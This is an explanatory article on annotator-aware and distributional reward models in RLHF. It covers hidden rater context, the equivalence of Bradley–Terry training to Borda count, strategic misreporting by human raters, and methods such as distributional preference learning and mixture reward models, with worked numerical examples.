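# Annotator-aware and distributional reward models: hidden rater context and strategic misreporting

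## What is hidden rater context, and why does it invite misreporting?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses by how much people would like them. To train one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the model to the answers. These people are raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers. Developers usually pool all raters' choices as though one person had made them. Annotator-aware and distributional reward models drop that assumption. Some take the rater's identity as an input or sort raters into a few inferred groups, and others give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score.

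Researchers built these models because raters disagree and because pooling their choices works much like an election. A voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating her preferences on the ballot, and a rater can sometimes do the same with her ratings. A reward model that represents disagreement might remove this opportunity or create new ones.

### From labels to a policy

The wider procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. A language model produces pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and raters give each pair a preference label by marking the response they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, so that its scores make the observed labels as likely as possible. After that, reinforcement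 learning adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses to prompts. A rater's labels influence the policy only through the reward model's scores, and that influence extends to prompts she never saw.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy directly on the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules learned from data, still treats this method as a way of aggregating preferences because it minimises a loss over everyone's labels together.

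Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat u(a)$ for the score of response $a$. The model sets the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}}=\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that minimise the average of $-\log P$ over the labels, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made. Confident wrong predictions cost the most under this loss.

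The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise, since a rater may waver between two responses of nearly equal quality, but not for two raters who consistently disagree. If 60% of labels favour $a$ over $b$, everyone may find $a$ slightly better, or three raters in five may find it far better while the others find it far worse. Trained on that pair alone, a Bradley–Terry model scores $a$ about 0.41 higher than $b$ in both cases.

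### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, state this difficulty in a general form. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's label but is not an input to the reward model. The utility $u(a,z)$ depends on both the response $a$ and the context $z$, which varies from label to label according to some distribution. In a given context the rater picks the response with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a win for each. Averaging over contexts gives $p(a,b)$, the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. The training procedure has only these shares to work with, and it must explain them with one function $\hat u(a)$, although many functions $u(\cdot,z)$ produced them.

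The most obvious candidate for $z$ is the rater's identity, but it could also be the day of the week, which might affect raters' preferences. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so merging the two halves makes the criterion hidden context. Even a single rater's inconsistency counts, if $z$ stands for a random error in her judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context, and it is hard to think of a large label set without it.

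They illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful, and some of the responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers come from high-income families. Most labels then favour responses that leave out the grant, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while low-income students lose advice they need to see how they could afford college.

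Suppose 20% of students are low-income and 80% are high-income. A response about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one, while a response about something else is worth 0 to both. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning it is better on average, but 80% of students will label the other response as better. A label records which response someone prefers but not how strongly, so comparisons cannot in general identify average utility.

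### Pooled labels as a Borda election

What does training do with the shares, then, if it does not average the utilities? Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks the responses by Borda count. This is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from that voter for every candidate below it. The version for labels is

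$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of responses and each response scores ½ against itself. In words, the Borda count of $a$ is how often raters prefer it, on average, across all its possible opponents. The theorem states that $\hat u(a)>\hat u(b)$ exactly when $BC(a)>BC(b)$.

The proof rests on the first-order condition, the requirement that at the minimum of the loss a small change in any score brings no improvement. For each response $a$ it comes down to

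$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

On the left is the total of wins that the fitted model predicts for $a$ against all its rivals, and on the right is the total in the labels. Training makes the two totals agree. (The full version adds a small penalty, $\lambda\hat u(a)$, on the left. It keeps the scores finite when some response loses every comparison.)

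The response with more wins in the labels must therefore have the higher score. Suppose $a$ had more wins than $b$ but no higher a score. The model would then predict at least as many wins for $b$ as for $a$ against any third response, and would give $a$ at most an even chance of beating $b$. So the predicted total for $a$ could not exceed that for $b$. But the predicted totals equal the observed ones, and $a$'s observed total is higher, which is a contradiction. The argument only requires the totals to match, so the model can still be quite wrong about any particular pair.

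*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, with later rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford. All of them assumed that choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the analysis to raters whose preferences conflict. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any response any score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which applies the theorem to rankings of AI models, points out that it may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Real label sets rarely cover pairs so evenly, and training a neural network on one response also shifts its scores for similar ones, so it is safer to treat a deployed reward model as an approximate Borda count than as an exact one.

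As part of a proof, Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three responses where the Borda ranking is far from what one might expect.

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Share of wins against *a*, *b*, *c* | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.57 |
| *b* | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.60 |
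| *c* | always 2 | 2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.33 |

Response $a$ has by far the highest average utility. It also beats each of its rivals in 60% of labels, unlike the better option in the Pell Grant example, which the majority opposed. Response $b$ still ranks first, because it beats $c$ more reliably than $a$ does. Without $c$, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.55 to 0.45. The order of $a$ and $b$ therefore depends on how each compares with $c$, even though $c$ is not a serious contender.

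Siththaranjan and colleagues see a benefit as well as a harm in this. A Borda count in effect replaces each utility with its rank among the alternatives in the same context, so extreme likes and dislikes lose weight. That hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a minority with violent preferences, which they warn could be quite dangerous to cater to. When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, Borda count and average utility rank the responses in the same order under mild conditions.

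### How two raters can turn the result

The dependence on third responses also lets a rater gain by misreporting. Suppose five raters rank three responses. Three rank them $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, and the other two rank them $b$, $a$, $c$. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, $a$ wins with 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, while $b$ gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

Now the two who favour $b$ report the order $b$, $c$, $a$. They have moved $a$ from second place to last, below $c$, which everyone considers the worst response. Response $a$ drops to 6 points, $b$ stays at 7 and $c$ gains 2, so $b$ wins, as the two wanted.

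The two raters answer falsely only when comparing $a$ with $c$. They still truthfully report that they prefer their favourite, $b$, to each of the others. With honest labels, a Bradley–Terry model estimates a chance of about 60% that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, which matches the three raters in five who do. With the false labels, the fitted scores are roughly 0 for $b$, −0.31 for $a$ and −1.55 for $c$, and the estimated chance falls to 42%, even though no label comparing $a$ with $b$ has changed.

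The trick is risky because the majority can use it too. If the three raters in the majority report $a$, $c$, $b$, the totals become 6 for $a$, 5 for $c$ and 4 for $b$. Response $a$ wins again, but $c$, which all five raters consider the worst, is only one point behind.

A single voter can sometimes change the result of an election by misreporting her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with five voters and four candidates, where candidate C beats A by 10 Borda points to 9. If a voter who actually prefers A first and C second ranks C last instead, C loses two points and A wins by 9 to 8.

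Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from voting theory that raters may have an incentive to misreport in order to influence a reward model's learned scores, but they did not observe any rater doing so. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a short talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) also speaks of raters having an incentive to game their preferences. The two raters in the example also need some idea of how the others will answer, which a contractor labelling isolated pairs may well lack. Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of other people's preferences can weaken the incentive, but they would not rely on it, and they compare doing so to computer security through obscurity.

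### Misreporting, strategyproofness and an impossibility theorem

Misreporting means giving labels that differ from one's real preferences in order to change the trained system. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the idea exact. Each rater $i$ has a true reward function, and an honest rater's labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities that this function implies. A rater who misreports draws her labels from some other reward function. What she cares about is $J_i$, the value of the final policy as measured by her *true* function. A training method $\hat\pi$ is strategyproof if, for every rater and every possible false report,

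$$\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{*},D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big],$$

where $D_i^{*}$ are her honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ her false ones, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's labels, whatever those may be. Put plainly, no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

A single profitable lie in one situation is enough to fail this standard. The five-rater election fails it even though two people lied, because once one of them has reported $b$, $c$, $a$, the other gets a tie at 7 points by reporting honestly and an outright win for $b$ by lying too. The definition also measures gain by the policy, so a rater gains nothing from a lie that changes the reward scores but not the policy's behaviour.

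It would be natural to look for a better voting rule. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that the search has narrow limits. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem as follows. Take any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options and that accepts every possible ranking from the voters. Then at least one of these holds:

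- one fixed voter always gets her favourite, so the rule is a dictatorship;
- some option can never win, however people vote;
- in some situation, a voter can gain by misreporting.

Few people would accept a dictatorship or an option that cannot win, so in practice voters can sometimes gain by misreporting. Randomness helps only a little, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule with a random element must be a lottery over rules in which either at most one voter's ballot counts or at most two options can win. This result matters here because language models commonly choose their responses with some randomness. An and Du note that the theorem still applies when a neural network learns the rule, though designers can at least measure how often an attack succeeds and train against it.

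The theorem applies only when there are at least three options. With two, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, so a rater who labelled a single pair, with nothing else at stake, would lose nothing by being honest. Pooling labels creates the incentive to misreport, because a rater's label on one pair also affects comparisons between other responses.

It also assumes that voters may hold any preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example where preferences are more limited. Three raters score a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to her own opinion. The first thinks the response deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the system takes the average and everyone reports honestly, the score is 5, but the first rater can bring it down to 4, closer to her opinion, by reporting 0. If the system takes the median, the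 score is 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The aggregation rule, the step that turns many opinions into one objective, can therefore determine whether a rater gains by misreporting.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result concerns whether a profitable lie exists, not how often one does. Borda does fairly well on frequency compared with other rules that award points by position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Donald Saari found that, among these rules, Borda has the fewest situations where a small percentage of voters can change the outcome.

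Even rare manipulation does harm. Conitzer and Walsh note, among other problems, that well-informed voters gain influence over the rest and that nobody learns how popular the losing options really were. The loss of information seems more serious for a reward model, because the labels are its evidence of what people want.

### Gaming, error and honest disagreement

An unusual label can still be sincere. A sixth rater might actually prefer $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. Her labels would exactly match those of the two strategic raters, who misreported their preferences. She disagrees with the others, but a system meant to reflect a varied population should count her view. The labels alone can't distinguish her from the strategic raters, because nobody recorded what each rater actually preferred.

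A rater may also mislabel by mistake, with no strategic aim, by clicking the wrong button, skimming a long response or misreading the instructions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking labels from unvetted users by giving each user responses from two models of known unequal quality and treating a preference for the better model's response as a sign of careful labelling. This is a sensible test for carelessness but a less reliable one for strategy. It would count a false vote for $c$ over $a$ against the rater if $a$ came from the plainly better model, but it would penalise the sincere sixth rater equally, and a strategic rater who recognised the test pairs could answer those honestly.

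Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish strategic raters from the attackers in research on corrupted data, which usually assumes that someone has tampered with a fixed fraction of the samples. A strategic rater wants a particular policy and will label honestly whenever that helps her get it. Their paper also defines misreporting as a choice of reward function, made before any label exists, and does not let raters flip individual labels afterwards. Labels are noisy, so a rater who reversed a label that contradicted her real preference would be correcting an error rather than gaming the result.

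The term also doesn't imply a moral judgment. Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" as a technical word for misreporting one's preferences for strategic reasons, and they grant that it need not be manipulative in the everyday sense. A low-income student who exaggerated her dislike of every rival response to keep the Pell Grant advice in the chatbot would be misreporting, but on the invented numbers above, she would also make the average student better off.

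In the five-rater example, the lie works because the reward model has a single number for each response and no record of who supplied which label. It adds two raters' invented dislike of $a$ to the same total as everyone else's honest opinion. Other reward models can output a distribution of utilities for each response, or record which rater gave each label. Does the same lie still work when the model can represent disagreement between raters?

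## How does a distributional reward model represent disagreement?

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities, with a probability for each. A response that every rater finds passable then looks different from one that half of them love and half of them hate, even if the averages are equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a simple method of this kind, distributional preference learning (DPL), which uses the usual anonymous labels and changes only the model's output and the training loss.

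DPL models a label as a comparison between two random draws, one from response $a$'s utility distribution and one from response $b$'s. It assumes the rater prefers the response with the higher drawn utility. Training finds the distributions that make the observed labels most probable.

### The mean-and-variance version

One version gives each response a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The network has two outputs per response. The first is the mean $\mu$. The second passes through the function $\log(1+e^x)$, which is always positive, and becomes the standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2$. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is therefore

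$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $x$.

Suppose $a$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, while $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model gives $a$ a $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2.25+4}) = \Phi(0.4) \approx 65.5\%$ chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.42 if the rater prefers $a$ and 1.07 if she prefers $b$. If the means stay the same but the standard deviations fall to 0.3 and 0.4, the chance rises to 97.7% and the losses become 0.02 and 3.78. Narrow distributions reduce the loss when raters agree but greatly increase it when they disagree, so training on contested pairs tends to widen them. A Bradley–Terry model can respond to a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together.

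### The categorical version

The other version drops the bell curve. It fixes $n$ evenly spaced utilities $u_1<\dots<u_n$, and the network gives each response a probability for every one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten utilities between 0 and 1. Write $p_i$ for the probability that $a$ has utility $u_i$, and $q_j$ for the probability that $b$ has utility $u_j$. A label that prefers $a$ to $b$ then costs

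$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i>j}p_i\,q_j+\tfrac12\sum_{i}p_i\,q_i\Big).$$

The first sum is the probability that $a$ draws the higher utility, and the second counts each tie as half a win.

In the Pell Grant example, suppose the response about the grant has probability 0.2 on the highest utility, for the low-income students, and 0.8 on the lowest. The rival response has all its probability on the second-lowest utility. The grant response wins only when it draws the highest utility, so it wins with probability 0.2. The loss is $-\log 0.2=1.61$ on a low-income student's label and $-\log 0.8=0.22$ on a high-income student's. The average loss is 0.50, the lowest any model can achieve on labels that split 80 to 20. A model that placed the 0.2 on the third-lowest utility would do equally well, because labels do not record strength of preference.

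### Majorities and false labels

A normal distribution cannot concentrate its probability at two separate values like this. With the utilities used earlier, 10 for a fifth of students and −1 for the rest, the grant response has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. Given these correct figures and a rival fixed at 0, the mean-and-variance formula predicts that $\Phi(1.2/4.4)$, or 61%, of students prefer the grant response, but in the labels only 20% do. Training would therefore push the mean below zero, and the model would again rank the grant advice last.

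In general, $\Phi$ exceeds one half only when $\mu_a$ exceeds $\mu_b$, so if the mean-and-variance model reproduces the labels on a pair, its means rank that pair as the majority does. The spread adds information but does not correct that ranking.

In the five-rater election, two raters who favoured $b$ falsely put $a$ below $c$. With their false labels, $a$ gets 60% of the vote against $b$ and 60% against $c$, while everyone prefers $b$ to $c$. The Bradley–Terry model could not match all three figures, and its fit put $b$ first. A mean-and-variance model can match them closely with $a$ ranked first by mean. If $a$ has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and $b$ and $c$ have means of 0 and −0.03 with standard deviations of 0.01, the model predicts 60% for $a$ over $b$, 61% for $a$ over $c$ and 98% for $b$ over $c$.

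Response $a$ still has the highest mean, so a policy trained on the means would choose it, and the lie would fail. But the false labels make $a$ look highly contested and $b$ look safe, although nothing in the honest labels indicated that $a$ was more divisive than $b$. A developer who avoided contested responses would choose $b$, as the two raters wanted. This toy case has only three responses, and a neural network that scores many thousands, with a single label for most pairs, will match the shares only roughly.

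### More labels do not shrink the spread

DPL's spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, which does not shrink with more data, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and does shrink. After ten thousand tosses of a biased coin, one knows very precisely that it lands heads 60% of the time, but the next toss is as uncertain as before. Similarly, if 20% of students prefer the grant response, more labels will give a more precise estimate of that share but will not bring it to 0%. A model with no spread would have an infinite loss on every minority label, so Siththaranjan and colleagues expect the spread to remain even with infinite data.

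The formula has no other source of randomness, so the spread $\sigma$ must account for everything that makes labels inconsistent. A response that divides raters into two groups with firm, opposing views can have the same $\sigma$ as one that each rater finds hard to judge. The spread can also be narrow for a kind of prompt that was missing from the training data, because nothing in the loss widens the distribution for such prompts.

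Some later models aim to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also extends Bradley–Terry from scores to distributions, and it reports recognising both kinds better than earlier models. Such uncertainty estimates are useful for making a policy cautious about unreliable scores, but they can mislead someone looking for disagreement, because high uncertainty may only mean that the response is unusual.

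### What $r^2$ reports, and the first tests

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrowed a measure from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}[\hat{\mathcal D}(a)]\big]}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal D}(a)$ is the predicted distribution for response $a$, and $\hat\mu(a)$ is its mean. The numerator is the variance of the means across responses, and the denominator adds the average variance within a response. If half the responses have a mean of 0 and half have a mean of 2, the means have a variance of 1. If the variance within each response is also 1, $r^2$ is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the response accounts for nearly all the variation in utility, and $1-r^2$ is the share that the model attributes to hidden context. For a single response, the variance of its distribution indicates how much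 variation the model attributes to hidden context, and Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage designers to read the high-variance responses.

The first test of DPL used an artificial problem in which each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, a coin flip decides whether the utility is $2a$ or zero, and the result is hidden from the model. The average utility is $a$ in both ranges, so the responses at the top are the best on average and also the only contested ones. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which places those responses in the middle of the ranking because they lose to almost every other response half the time. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8. Applying the definition of $r^2$ to the true utilities gives about 0.34, so hidden context accounts for about two thirds of the variation,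 although it affects only a fifth of the responses.

The second test used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Even with the two halves merged, a model could often tell from the prompt which criterion applied, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion better, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, roughly as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their raters. The reward models were versions of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, with new output layers.

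| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower $r^2$ on the mixed labels, without any information about which criterion lay behind which label. (Ranking responses by the low end of these distributions also made the models less likely to favour harmful answers.)

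Individual values of $r^2$ are harder to interpret. The categorical model gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, the same value the mean-and-variance model gave for the mixture, so no fixed value of $r^2$ signals hidden context. The categorical model's training included a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which may partly explain its lower values. The measure also counts differences in mean between responses to different prompts, although no label compares such responses. Most importantly, every quantity in the formula comes from the model itself. The test shows that predicted spread rises when someone deliberately mixes two criteria, but not whether the spread on a particular response matches the disagreement of actual raters. Checking that requires several labels for the same item.

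### Distributions learned from scores

Much of the later work starts from ratings on a scale instead of choices between pairs. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model on scores for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each attribute, the model predicts a series of quantiles, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on of the scores fall. It learns them with an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when 90% of the scores fall below the prediction. A second network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the model uses these weights to average the attributes' quantiles.

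On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, Dorka's model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that outputs single scores, reached 90.8, and a Bradley–Terry model of the same size reached 83.6. ArmoRM is the fairer comparison because both models learn from attribute scores, and the gain over it is slight. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the quantiles are right.

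The averaging step can hide a conflict between attributes of the kind in Anthropic's data. Suppose everyone gives a response the top score for helpfulness and the bottom score for harmlessness, and the two attributes count equally. Every averaged quantile then falls exactly halfway between those scores, so the final distribution is a single point. Disagreement among raters about one attribute still shows up in the final distribution.

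Other designs are closer to categorical DPL. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) predicts the distribution of a crowd's preferences with an optimal-transport loss, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the correct category. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns probabilities for ordered quality levels and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of its general framework in which the shape of the distribution is fixed.

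Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, revisited the mean-and-variance model. They found that it performed about as well as Bradley–Terry and that its means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the mean. Because comparisons alone do not fix the scale of the mean or the spread, they added two coarse labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar of quality. This weakened the correlation and, after training on one dataset, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the models in the comparison did not have them, so some of the gain may come from the judgement of the labelling models.

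### Does predicted spread match real disagreement?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models against raters' separate judgements of the same items. It used individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been public only in pooled form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where no rater had more than a slight preference.

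Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and traced over 75% of disagreements partly to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. Errors in the responses, which some raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

They then tested how well each reward model could identify the strongly diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, the disagreement score combined the gap with the spreads.

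| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

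The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, even with every rater's label in the training data. DPL's original loss did slightly better than guessing, but it barely predicted which response raters preferred. That poor prediction of preferences may be specific to this experiment. Siththaranjan and colleagues had found their mean-and-variance model about as accurate on helpfulness labels (68.4%) as a standard one (68.2%), and Fang and colleagues also found the two kinds of model comparable.

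Zhang and colleagues' revised loss uses more of what raters reported. A difference between the two draws of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training matches the predicted share of each rating to its share among the raters. The revision also drops DPL's assumption that the two draws are independent. A rater who likes detail will probably like both of two detailed responses, so her utilities for them are positively correlated. With a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference falls to $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\sigma_a\sigma_b$. In the earlier worked example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the chance that $a$ wins from 66% to 71%. The classifier was still the best detector of disagreement. It learned directly from the scores and flagged a response when it gave high probability to both a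 1 and a 5.

Even 0.648 is modest, because the classifier would put a diverging pair and an ordinary one in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

Single scores are least reliable when raters disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared each response's average rating with its scores from leading reward models. The correlation was substantially lower for the responses that divided raters most. Some drop is expected, because responses with many high and many low ratings have averages near the middle, which leaves less variation to predict.

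Other researchers check whether predicted variance rises with the variance of human labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why this measure can mislead. If 20% of people approve of something and the model predicts 80%, the variance is 0.16 either way, so the model scores perfectly on this measure despite getting the majority wrong. Comparing whole distributions is safer, and training on them also seems to work better. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), which includes ratings of offensive language, some models that learned the full distribution of ratings tracked human variance better than models trained to predict the variance itself. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language-model judges to match the distribution of preferences and reduced the mean squared error to 0.0764.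 That beat every baseline but still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of a reward model's output with individual ratings. Its model assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and response, until a reward remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form one cluster or several. Wang and colleagues trained the model on attribute scores and compared its output with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings that Zhang and colleagues released.

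For helpfulness, the predicted distribution was on average 0.80 points from the raters' distribution on the five-point scale, where distance is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Predicting the same overall distribution for every response gave a distance of 1.03, so the model does learn something about individual responses. For correctness, the model was closer to the raters than this constant prediction on the same measure (0.85 against 1.02), but farther from them on two other measures of distance. A perfect result was not possible, because three to five ratings show only roughly what a population thinks.

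The model also produced several peaks more often where raters disagreed more. It did so for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, for 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But several peaks are only a weak sign of disagreement. Ratings differed by two or more points on 43% of responses overall, and if the model's rates hold across the whole dataset, that share rises only to about 53% among responses where the model produced several peaks.

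All these models describe one response at a time. If two responses each have one peak at high scores and another at low scores, the output doesn't show whether the same raters like both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves this information by learning a small weighted set of complete reward functions. Each function ranks every response and so represents one coherent point of view. For any pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the method aims to make the total weight of the functions that prefer $a$ equal the share of raters who prefer $a$. Training adds one function at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining errors.

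Small sets of weighted reward functions matched raters' vote shares better than the best possible single function could. This is a weak test, because a single function without noise in effect predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. On a 60–40 split, its squared error is at least 0.16, while two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce the error to zero. The functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because the labels don't identify the raters and many different mixtures of viewpoints would produce the same shares.

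## How can a reward model take account of who the rater is?

The models described so far treat every label as anonymous. Labelling platforms can usually record which labels came from the same person, using only an arbitrary ID number. A reward model trained with these IDs can learn that the raters who like the Pell Grant response on one prompt also tend to agree on other prompts, and it can give the same response different scores for different people.

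A reward model has to represent each rater in some form to take account of who they are. It can use recorded facts such as age or country, but these help some models more than others. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested such facts in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from language models. A 70-billion-parameter model predicted which of two replies a person preferred with 53.9% accuracy when given their demographic details, 54.4% without them, and 57.8% when given examples of their earlier choices. A 3-billion-parameter model, however, gained more from the demographic details than from the examples.

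The reward models in this section infer a representation of each rater from her labels. Depending on the design, this representation is a type from a short list, a point in an abstract space, or a set of weights on shared reward functions.

### A short list of types

A mixture reward model assumes that the population consists of $K$ latent types. Type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the raters, and all its members have the same reward function $r_k$. If $a_j$ is the response that a rater preferred in her $j$-th pair and $b_j$ is the one she turned down, the model gives her whole set of labels the probability

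$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j}\sigma\big(r_k(a_j)-r_k(b_j)\big).$$

The product runs over all her labels, so a single type has to account for every choice she made. Without the ID numbers, the model could attribute each of her labels to a different type.

The types' reward functions and each rater's type are both unknown at the start, but either would be fairly easy to work out from the other. Training therefore alternates between estimating the two, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation. It starts with arbitrary reward functions and calculates the chance that each rater belongs to each type. It then refits each type's reward function on all the labels, weighting each label by the chance that its rater belongs to that type, and resets each share $\pi_k$ to the average of those chances. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

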